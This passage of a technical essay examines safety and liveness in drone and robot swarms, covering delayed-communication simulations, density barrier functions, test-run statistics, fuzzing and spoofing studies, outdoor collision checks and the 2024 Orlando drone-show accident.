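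The chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, whatever the dependence between robots. For 1,000 robots that sum is 10 per cent, so 9.5 per cent is already close to the worst case. Correlation therefore makes the liveness prediction less reliable than the safety prediction, as long as the true risk per robot is 1 in 10,000. That may be hard to establish, because a rate measured while the radio works well excludes collisions that happen when it fails for all the robots at once.

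Lerman and colleagues thought strong correlations were unlikely among fairly independent robots that act on local information. This seems right for robots scattered across an arena, but less so for the e-pucks, because one robot with dead motors could hold back its neighbours. Robots that share a radio channel also share a source of error, because they all get old information when the channel slows down.

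### A hundred drones on one radio channel

Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated a drone swarm whose controller uses an average in one layer and individual positions in another. The routing layer steers each drone towards a shared goal, following a plan calculated in advance from the density of the crowd. A correction pushes drones out of places that are more crowded than planned. A pairwise barrier filter then adjusts each drone's velocity to keep it away from its neighbours.

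The drones take turns to broadcast, so each waits longer between turns as the swarm grows. At 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round takes 125 milliseconds with 25 drones and 500 milliseconds with 100. Between a neighbour's broadcasts, a drone relies on its last measurement of that neighbour's position.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues varied the length of a turn separately from the number of drones to test the same delay at three swarm sizes. The drones had to pass through a gate 2.31 metres wide. The table shows the share of drones that collided at least once.

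| Time between a drone's broadcasts | 25 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 ms | 0 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 250 ms | 7% | 48% | 95% |
| 250 ms, all swarms starting equally crowded | 19% | 54% | 95% |

With the same measurement noise but no delay, no drones collided at any of the three swarm sizes, so old information caused the collisions. The larger swarms still did worse when all the swarms started at the same spacing (last row), so crowding at the start explains only part of the difference between swarm sizes.

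The simulator made the results too favourable by redrawing the measurement noise every 10 milliseconds, so that errors tended to cancel out. A real receiver keeps one reading until the next broadcast. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues held the noise between broadcasts for 100 drones, 0.2 per cent collided with a delay of 75 milliseconds, 6.3 per cent with 100 and 48 per cent with 125. The 0.2 per cent was a single pair among the 1,000 drones simulated over ten runs. Without the delay, held noise still caused no collisions.

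The delay hardly affected throughput, the number of drones reaching the goal per second. The largest loss was about a tenth, from 6.53 to 5.90, for 50 drones with two gates to choose from. With 100 drones, a single gate and a half-second delay, every drone collided at least once, yet throughput was 3.67, compared with 3.69 without the delay. Anyone who measured only throughput would conclude that the swarm was working normally.

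The two layers use a neighbour's position differently. With 100 drones and a half-second delay, the typical error in a close neighbour's position was 44 centimetres. The barrier keeps drones 70 centimetres apart and they touch at 30, so the margin is only 40 centimetres, less than the typical error. The routing layer uses the same outdated positions, but only to estimate density, and a crowd that moves together has about the same density half a second later. The delay raised the typical error in density from 8 to 40 per cent, but inside crowds the estimates were only 3 per cent too low on average.

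In the swarm without delay, switching off the density correction cut throughput by a fifth for 50 drones and by more than a third for 100, so the correction was not robust merely because it had little effect.

The simulation probably still overstates liveness, because drones that collide fly on undamaged and count as arrivals. In reality, some would fall or block the gate, which would lower throughput and make the safety failure a liveness failure as well.

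### Correcting the delay in each layer

Mikołajczyk and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict where each neighbour is now from its last four broadcasts. They used two gates to send the predictions to one layer, both or neither.

| Layer that uses predictions | Collided, 50 drones at 250 ms | Arrivals per second | Collided, 100 drones at 500 ms | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
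| Neither | 35% | 5.90 | 100% | 5.23 |
| Routing only | 35% | 5.97 | 100% | 5.19 |
| Barrier filter only | 0.4% | 6.75 | 11% | 4.27 |
| Both | 0.4% | 6.63 | 8% | 4.00 |
| No delay | 0 | 6.53 | 0 | 4.97 |

Predictions in the barrier filter prevented most of the collisions, while those in the routing layer made almost no difference. The larger swarm became safer but arrived more slowly, and about one drone in ten still collided. The predictor also introduces errors. At 125 milliseconds, 50 drones had no collisions without the predictor, but 0.4 per cent collided when they used it.

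In the main runs, a simpler predictor that fits a straight line through the last four broadcasts tolerated less delay than the network. With held noise, it was about as safe as the network at delays of up to 250 milliseconds, so the network's advantage may not carry over to real radios.

Increasing the required safety distance from 70 to 90 centimetres raised the share of a 50-drone swarm that collided at the single gate from 48 to 72 per cent. The drones couldn't stay that far apart in front of a narrow gate, so the filter had to relax its constraints more often, and did so where the drones were most tightly packed.

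More accurate position measurements didn't always help liveness either. In a layout with a pillar behind the gate, 36 per cent of a 50-drone swarm never reached the goal when the drones knew one another's exact positions, compared with 8 per cent when the measurements were noisy. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that noise breaks symmetrical standoffs, as it does when two robots meet head-on in open space.

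Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe the study as ongoing work. The simulated drones move in a flat plane, change velocity instantly and know their own positions exactly. The routing layer's robustness also depends on a plan made in advance for a known layout. Drones that had to plan their routes in flight from density estimates would rely much more on their neighbours' positions, and the study does not establish whether the delay would then affect routing too.

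### Barriers that limit density

Mathematicians have tried to add safety to models of averages by applying barrier functions to the whole swarm. In *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026) treat a very large swarm as a continuous density, the share of the swarm per square metre at each point. Their barrier at each point is the maximum allowed density minus the actual density. As with two robots, the controller limits how fast this difference may shrink as it approaches zero. They prove that a density that starts below the maximum stays below it, provided there is always a velocity that satisfies this limit.

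This safety guarantee concerns the density, so to relate it to collisions, Gao and colleagues consider two robots placed independently at random according to that density. If the cap is *c*, the probability that the second robot is within a distance *d* of the first is at most *cπd*², the cap multiplied by the area of a circle of radius *d*.

Suppose 100 robots are spread over 1,000 square metres, and the cap is 0.001 of the swarm per square metre, or one robot per 10 square metres. The probability that two randomly chosen robots are within half a metre of each other is at most 0.08 per cent. But 100 robots form 4,950 pairs, so if their positions are independent, about 3.9 pairs will be that close on average, and the chance that no pair is too close is about 2 per cent. To reduce the average to 0.01 pairs, the robots would have to be spread over about 39 hectares.

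The same 100 robots could also stand on a regular grid, at the same average density, with more than 3 metres between neighbours. Density therefore can't distinguish a safe arrangement from a dangerous one, because it doesn't show where individual robots are.

A finite swarm doesn't have an exact density either, so in the version for individual robots, each robot estimates the density from its neighbours' positions. Gao and colleagues prove that the result approaches the continuous one as the number of robots grows without limit, but they don't give a minimum distance between two robots in a swarm of a given size. The cap can also conflict with the task. In their simulation, the robots spread out to obey it, and Gao and colleagues note that this may prevent the swarm from matching a target pattern denser than the cap allows.

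*Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (Nurbekyan and Wu Fung, 2026) extends the method to robots that control their acceleration instead of their velocity. It limits crowding by capping one score for the whole swarm, which is the average of a value given to each pair of robots. The value is 1 if the two robots are in the same place and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm went round an obstacle and kept its score below the cap of 0.35.

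Using a single inequality is attractive because it replaces 4,950, one for each pair of robots, but any one pair has very little effect on it. Two robots in the same place add at most 0.0002 to the score. The swarm could satisfy the cap with 58 of its 100 robots at the same point, as long as the other 42 were far from them and from one another. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung state that their simulations don't establish a minimum separation for every pair. Mikołajczyk and colleagues kept a separate barrier filter on each drone for the same reason.

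Density limits could be more useful against hazards that involve the whole crowd, such as a queue that fills a doorway, which pairwise barriers don't prevent. Gao and colleagues also describe a barrier that limits the share of the swarm inside a chosen region, and an engineer could apply it to the floor in front of an exit. With 1,000 robots and a limit of 0.5 per cent, that area would hold at most five robots on average. Five robots might leave a way out of a wide hall, but they could easily block a single door.

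## Tests in simulation, outdoor flights and incidents

Engineers can avoid many of the simplifications in proofs and models by running the swarm in simulation or outdoors. This works well for liveness, because a moderate number of runs gives a fair estimate of how often the swarm does its job. Estimating how often rare accidents happen takes far more runs, and engineers can count only the events that someone thought to record.

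### What a number of runs can show

Suppose a swarm finishes its job in 90 of 100 runs. With 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate is between about 83 and 94 per cent. That estimate is precise enough for many customers.

Suppose the engineers want to show that harmful collisions are rare, and they see none in *n* runs. If a collision has probability *p* in each run, the probability of no collisions in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

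| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if all five cloakroom trials with real robots had been free of blockages, the true blockage rate could still have been almost half of all runs. Showing that collisions occur in at most 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a collision. At 200 seconds each, these would last 69 days without a break, and real robots also need charging, repairs and people to reset the arena. If one collision occurs, the test needs about 47,000 runs in total. Even a swarm ten times safer than required would have about a one in four chance of a collision during the first 30,000 runs.

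The arithmetic is the same for liveness. To show that a swarm finishes its job in 99.99 per cent of runs, engineers would also need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Liveness is easier to test mainly because its requirements are usually looser.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in a billion hours would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand computers running at once. Multiplying the failure rates of several redundant versions of a program, each tested to a modest standard, gives the failure rate of the combined system only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't establish this independence either.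 The 2006 reliability formula for the containment swarm also relies on robots failing independently.

An hour-long run with 100 robots can reasonably count as 100 robot-hours of testing for faults inside single robots, such as a motor that burns out. But it is only one trial for a hazard of the whole swarm, such as a queue in a doorway.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested and the events recorded. Thirty thousand runs without a recorded failure give no information about blocked exits if the arena has no doorway or the software records only collisions.

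Margapuri and colleagues try to learn more from each simulated run by recording how close the robots came to violating their separation limit. A run with a violation scores zero, and any other run scores its smallest safety margin, scaled so that runs are comparable. Near misses can reveal a problem before any robots collide. But the bound calculated from these scores covers only disturbances like those in the simulations, and the score measures only the separation between robots.

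### Looking for failures deliberately

Most random runs are uneventful, so testers also try to provoke failures. A common technique is fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual test cases and then varies the interesting ones. For ordinary software, a test is interesting if it runs code that no earlier test reached. This measure doesn't work well for swarms, because every robot repeats the same loop and a few tests run most of its code. The tests differ mainly in where the robots are and what they react to.

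*SWARMFLAWFINDER*, a tool built by Jung, Ahad and colleagues, measures these reactions. It adds an outside drone that interferes with the swarm without deliberately hitting it. To find out what each member reacts to, the tool removes one object at a time from the simulation and measures how much the member's position changes. When a test produces a new pattern of influences, the tool counts this as new behaviour and tries small variations of that test.

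Jung and colleagues searched 44 papers and 29 public code repositories for swarm algorithms to test. Of the 46 they obtained, only four were suitable. Twenty were incomplete or wouldn't run, and the researchers excluded another 22 because the drones didn't really cooperate or the software couldn't include an outside object.

A mission counted as a failure if it took more than about twice its usual time or if a member crashed into another member or an obstacle. The tool ran for 24 hours on each algorithm and produced 4,684 failed missions. Jung and colleagues reduced these to 42 distinct failures with 15 causes, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all 42.

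| Algorithm | Drones | Distinct crashes | Distinct failures of progress | Missions with a crash | Missions with too little progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | 4 | 17 | 3 | 708 | 846 |
| SocraticSwarm | 8 | 3 | 5 | 28 | 727 |
| Sciadro | 10 | 2 | 4 | 47 | 240 |
| Pietro's | 15 | 6 | 2 | 860 | 1,228 |
| Total | | 28 | 14 | 1,643 | 3,041 |

Jung and colleagues cite the 2005 definitions and treat crashes as safety violations and delays as liveness violations. Crashes make up two thirds of the distinct failures but only about a third of the failed missions. Each distinct crash turned up in 59 missions on average, compared with 217 for each distinct liveness failure, and the average was lower for crashes in all four algorithms. One kind of crash appeared in only three missions. This suggests that individual safety flaws are harder to find by testing than liveness flaws, even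 when the tester knows what to look for. However, the tool selected tests to provoke failures, so the counts don't show how often either kind would occur in normal use.

Some of the flaws were simple oversights. In Adaptive Swarm, the leader had no code for avoiding the drones behind it, because the developers expected it to stay in front. When the outside drone drove the leader back, the leader pushed a follower into a wall. Twenty-four hours of random testing had not found this flaw.

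The same program measured the swarm's progress by the average position of its drones, so the leader kept flying while one drone was stuck behind a wall, until the whole swarm stalled. In SocraticSwarm, drones bid for tasks, and the program could assign a task to a crashed drone and then wait for it forever, so a crash, which is a safety failure, could also cause a liveness failure.

Repairs that improved safety could also harm liveness. One repair to Adaptive Swarm made drones wait for slower members, and another made them avoid obstacles more readily. With all the repairs in place, the crashes disappeared, but the swarm still stalled or ran late in 104 test missions. Jung and colleagues explain that drones easily got stuck when they avoided obstacles so actively and also waited for one another. The researchers then halved their earlier increases to two settings and found no failures in another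 24 hours of testing.

### What the tester asks for

A testing tool can look only for violations of the properties it is given. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, wrote down five:

- Each drone keeps a safe distance from obstacles.
- Its speed stays within a limit.
- Its acceleration stays within a limit.
- Its distance from nearby members is neither too small nor too large.
- The swarm's average position gets closer to the goal from each interval to the next.

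All five are formally safety properties. The steady-progress rule replaces the requirement that the swarm eventually arrive, as the deadline did for Jung and colleagues. It may be too strict, because a swarm that correctly backs out of a dead end violates it.

The tool scores how close the swarm is to violating the five properties, then positions an outside drone where it should lower the score most. Zhou and colleagues tested three swarm algorithms and reported that their method was 17.75 per cent more effective on average than the best earlier one, and 38.4 per cent more efficient. They also reproduced some of the failures with real drones. They argue that the method of Jung and colleagues becomes too slow for large swarms. They calculate that it needs 26,600 extra experiments to work out what influenced each drone in one test of a 700-second mission with 15 drones.

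The scores can be wrong too. As printed, the formula for spacing takes the larger of two margins when it should take the smaller. Suppose drones must stay between 1 and 5 metres apart, and two are only half a metre apart. The margins are then −0.5 and 4.5 metres, so the printed formula gives 4.5, which indicates safe spacing. The released software may calculate this correctly, but a tester who made the same mistake in code could overlook drones that fly too close together.

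### When a search finds nothing

Jung and colleagues' final 24 hours without a failure are weaker evidence than they may seem, because in 24 hours their tool covered only about 64 per cent of influence patterns on average, compared with 29 per cent for random testing. They estimated this coverage against a nearly complete set of patterns, which they collected by placing the outside drone at points 20 centimetres apart throughout the space.

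In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) looked for missions in which a false position reading in one drone causes a different drone to crash or get stuck. Their first tool had an average success rate of 48.8 per cent against Vicsek's flocking algorithm but found no failures in Olfati-Saber's. A redesigned tool achieved 60.2 per cent against one of the two algorithms and 86.5 per cent against the other. An engineer who used only the first tool might have concluded that Olfati-Saber's algorithm was immune.

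Both tools succeeded more often with larger swarms. A position error too small to endanger a lone drone can still cause a crash in a swarm, because other drones react to it. These failures are hard to trace because the drone with the false reading isn't the one that crashes. A flight log would show when the collision happened, but an engineer who inspected the wreck might find no fault that explains it.

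*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports comparable results for ORCA and GLAS, two algorithms that robots use to avoid one another. In two simulators and on small drones, a single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide.

Swarm algorithms also depend on the software that controls each robot, and a proof about a swarm usually assumes that this software does what the algorithm tells it to do. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) used language models to look for logic errors in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots for single drones. The system proposed 428 possible flaws, and people eventually confirmed 105 distinct ones. In eight of these, the autopilot didn't properly apply a safeguard, such as a geofence, a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross.

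### Eight drones outdoors

A swarm can also check its own safety during a flight. This is easier in one respect than proving safety in advance, because the check only has to cover the next few seconds of one flight. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports outdoor tests of this approach with wind, GPS errors and unreliable radios.

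Every half second, each drone uses its estimated position and velocity to calculate a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds, allowing for a GPS error of 1.5 metres. It broadcasts the box, and each drone that receives it checks for overlap with its own box. If the two boxes are correct and don't overlap, the drones can't collide while both boxes remain valid. A drone that detects an overlap brakes and hovers until an operator on the ground gives the all-clear.

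Phillips and colleagues made 140 outdoor flights, counting each drone's flight separately, including six flights of a full swarm of eight drones. The drones followed a target on the ground over an area of 7,800 square metres. An operator then ordered all of them to the same point at the same altitude, as a faulty swarm controller might. The drones detected all 140 deliberate collision attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have hit each other, and avoided every collision.

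This is unusually direct evidence that a safety check can work on real hardware. By the rule for clean runs, 140 successes put the chance of a missed collision below about 2 per cent. That rule assumes the attempts are independent, but drones in the same flight share weather and a radio channel. If each full swarm flight counts as one trial, six successes only put the chance of a failure below 39 per cent. Ordering the drones to meet at one point may also be a fairly easy test, since their boxes stretch towards one another well before the drones meet.

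### What they had to simplify

The earlier Python version of the program was too slow for the small computer on each drone, so Phillips and colleagues wrote a new one in C++. They also used a simple model of motion, in which a drone continues at roughly its current velocity. The box is therefore closer to a forecast than to a list of everything the drone could do. For example, a hovering drone that suddenly accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared travels 20 metres in 4 seconds, so it could leave its box. Half a second later, the drone would calculate a new box from its new speed and the system would probably detect the problem, but with less warning.

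The avoidance manoeuvre is simple too. Braking and hovering works for quadrotors, but fixed-wing drones would need something else.

The first flights exposed a timing error. Each drone was supposed to spend at most 5 milliseconds calculating its box, but some calculations took 15 or 16. The program refined the box in rounds, each longer than the last, and started a new round whenever any time remained, even if there wasn't enough to finish it. Phillips and colleagues added a formula to predict how long the next round would take, which brought the longest calculations down to about 5 milliseconds.

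Each drone takes about 500 to 520 milliseconds to verify the next 4 seconds, including 300 to 500 milliseconds for radio broadcasting. Phillips and colleagues estimate that the method could handle 3,968 drones if calculation were the only limit. The checks took longer in the second set of flights, and the same formula gives about 630 drones with those times. The radios could support far fewer drones than either number, because every added drone competes for the same channel.

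### Lost messages and false alarms

On average, only about 60 per cent of the expected messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues reason that if each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If there is time for a drone to send five messages before a collision, the drones therefore have about a 99 per cent chance of detecting it.

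The four intervals between five messages have to fit into the 4-second look-ahead minus the radio delay. With a half-second delay, each interval can be up to 0.875 seconds long. The published formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, so it would allow longer gaps between messages when the radio is slower. The half-second interval used in the flights is short enough for typical delays under the corrected formula too.

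It isn't short enough for the slowest messages. In the second set of flights, each drone's slowest message took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. A delay of 2.8 seconds leaves 1.2 seconds, which is enough time to send three messages, with about a 94 per cent chance that at least one arrives. A drone that detects the danger at the last moment also has no time left to brake.

The 99 per cent figure also assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently. If interference blocks the channel for several seconds, all five fail. In the extreme case where five successive messages either all succeed or all fail, the chance of missing all of them is 40 per cent. Even with independent losses, reducing that chance below 1 in 10,000 takes 11 messages. At two per second, they span 5 seconds, which is longer than the look-ahead.

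A false alarm harms liveness because healthy drones stop and wait for the operator. False alarms can happen when a drone's box is larger than necessary. A drone first calculates its box in one 4-second step, which makes the box too large, then shrinks it by dividing the 4 seconds into smaller steps. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after a 1-millisecond calculation but not after a 50-millisecond one. For the flights, Phillips and colleagues limited the calculation to 5 milliseconds because calculating for longer shrank the box by less than the GPS error.

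They discuss false alarms but report no rate. In one flight they illustrate, the boxes stayed apart until the operator ordered the drones to meet. The perfect detection record is hard to judge without a rate, because a system that braked constantly would also have detected all 140 collisions. The number of false alarms per hour would also show whether such a swarm could get much work done.

### How little researchers fly outdoors

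Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarm control, verification or task management published at four major conferences over five years. Only 8 per cent, or about 26 papers, included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent, or about three, involved outdoor swarms of more than three drones.

The survey leaves out journals, and companies and armed forces may have flown larger swarms without publishing the results. Still, it shows that there is little public evidence about conditions that a simulator may leave out. Even the simulator that Phillips and colleagues used to prepare their flights assumed an ideal radio network, and radio delays and losses turned out to be the main limit on their method.

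### The Orlando drone show

Commercial light shows fly much larger groups of drones near the public. These groups aren't swarms in the sense of swarm intelligence, because designers plan the flight paths centrally and in advance. But official inquiries into accidents at shows give unusually detailed evidence about large groups of drones in use.

On 21 December 2024, drones collided at a show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew set up 500 drones and removed two that weren't ready. At lift-off, the layers of drones didn't rise evenly. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was out of position. As the drones moved into their first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the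 audience.

The misalignment also put the geofence too close to the spectators. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives details from the NTSB's final report of September 2026. The flight area was 18 metres out of place, and the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off. The drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute. It reached 106 km/h before crossing the boundary, and its last recorded speed was about 72 km/h. At its top speed it would cover almost 30 metres in a second, so a boundary near the audience left it very little room to stop. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), another local news report, traces the accident to an incorrect centre point in the show software, other configuration errors and poor oversight.

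The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing it and bringing the drones back would have been more dangerous. The others finished the show and landed normally, so the show was about 90 per cent successful when measured by the share of drones that completed their task.

The pilot had worked about 300 shows in three years, but this experience gave little protection against such a rare event. Even if no one had been injured at any of them, the rule for clean runs would only have implied a risk below about 1 per cent per show.

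The geofence, a form of containment, should have protected the audience even if nobody had foreseen the collisions. But mistakes during the same setup led to the collisions and weakened the geofence, so the two safeguards didn't fail independently. The pilot said that another five or ten minutes and one more pass through his checklist might have prevented the accident.

Drones can also fail together because they depend on the same signal. Yao and colleagues cite a Hong Kong show where GPS jamming caused 46 drones to crash. Multiplying the drones' individual failure rates would have made such an event look almost impossible.

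After the Orlando accident, the operator, Sky Elements, began requiring two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent checks of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Most of these changes address the mistakes investigators found. The larger safety zones could also protect spectators from failures that nobody has thought of yet.
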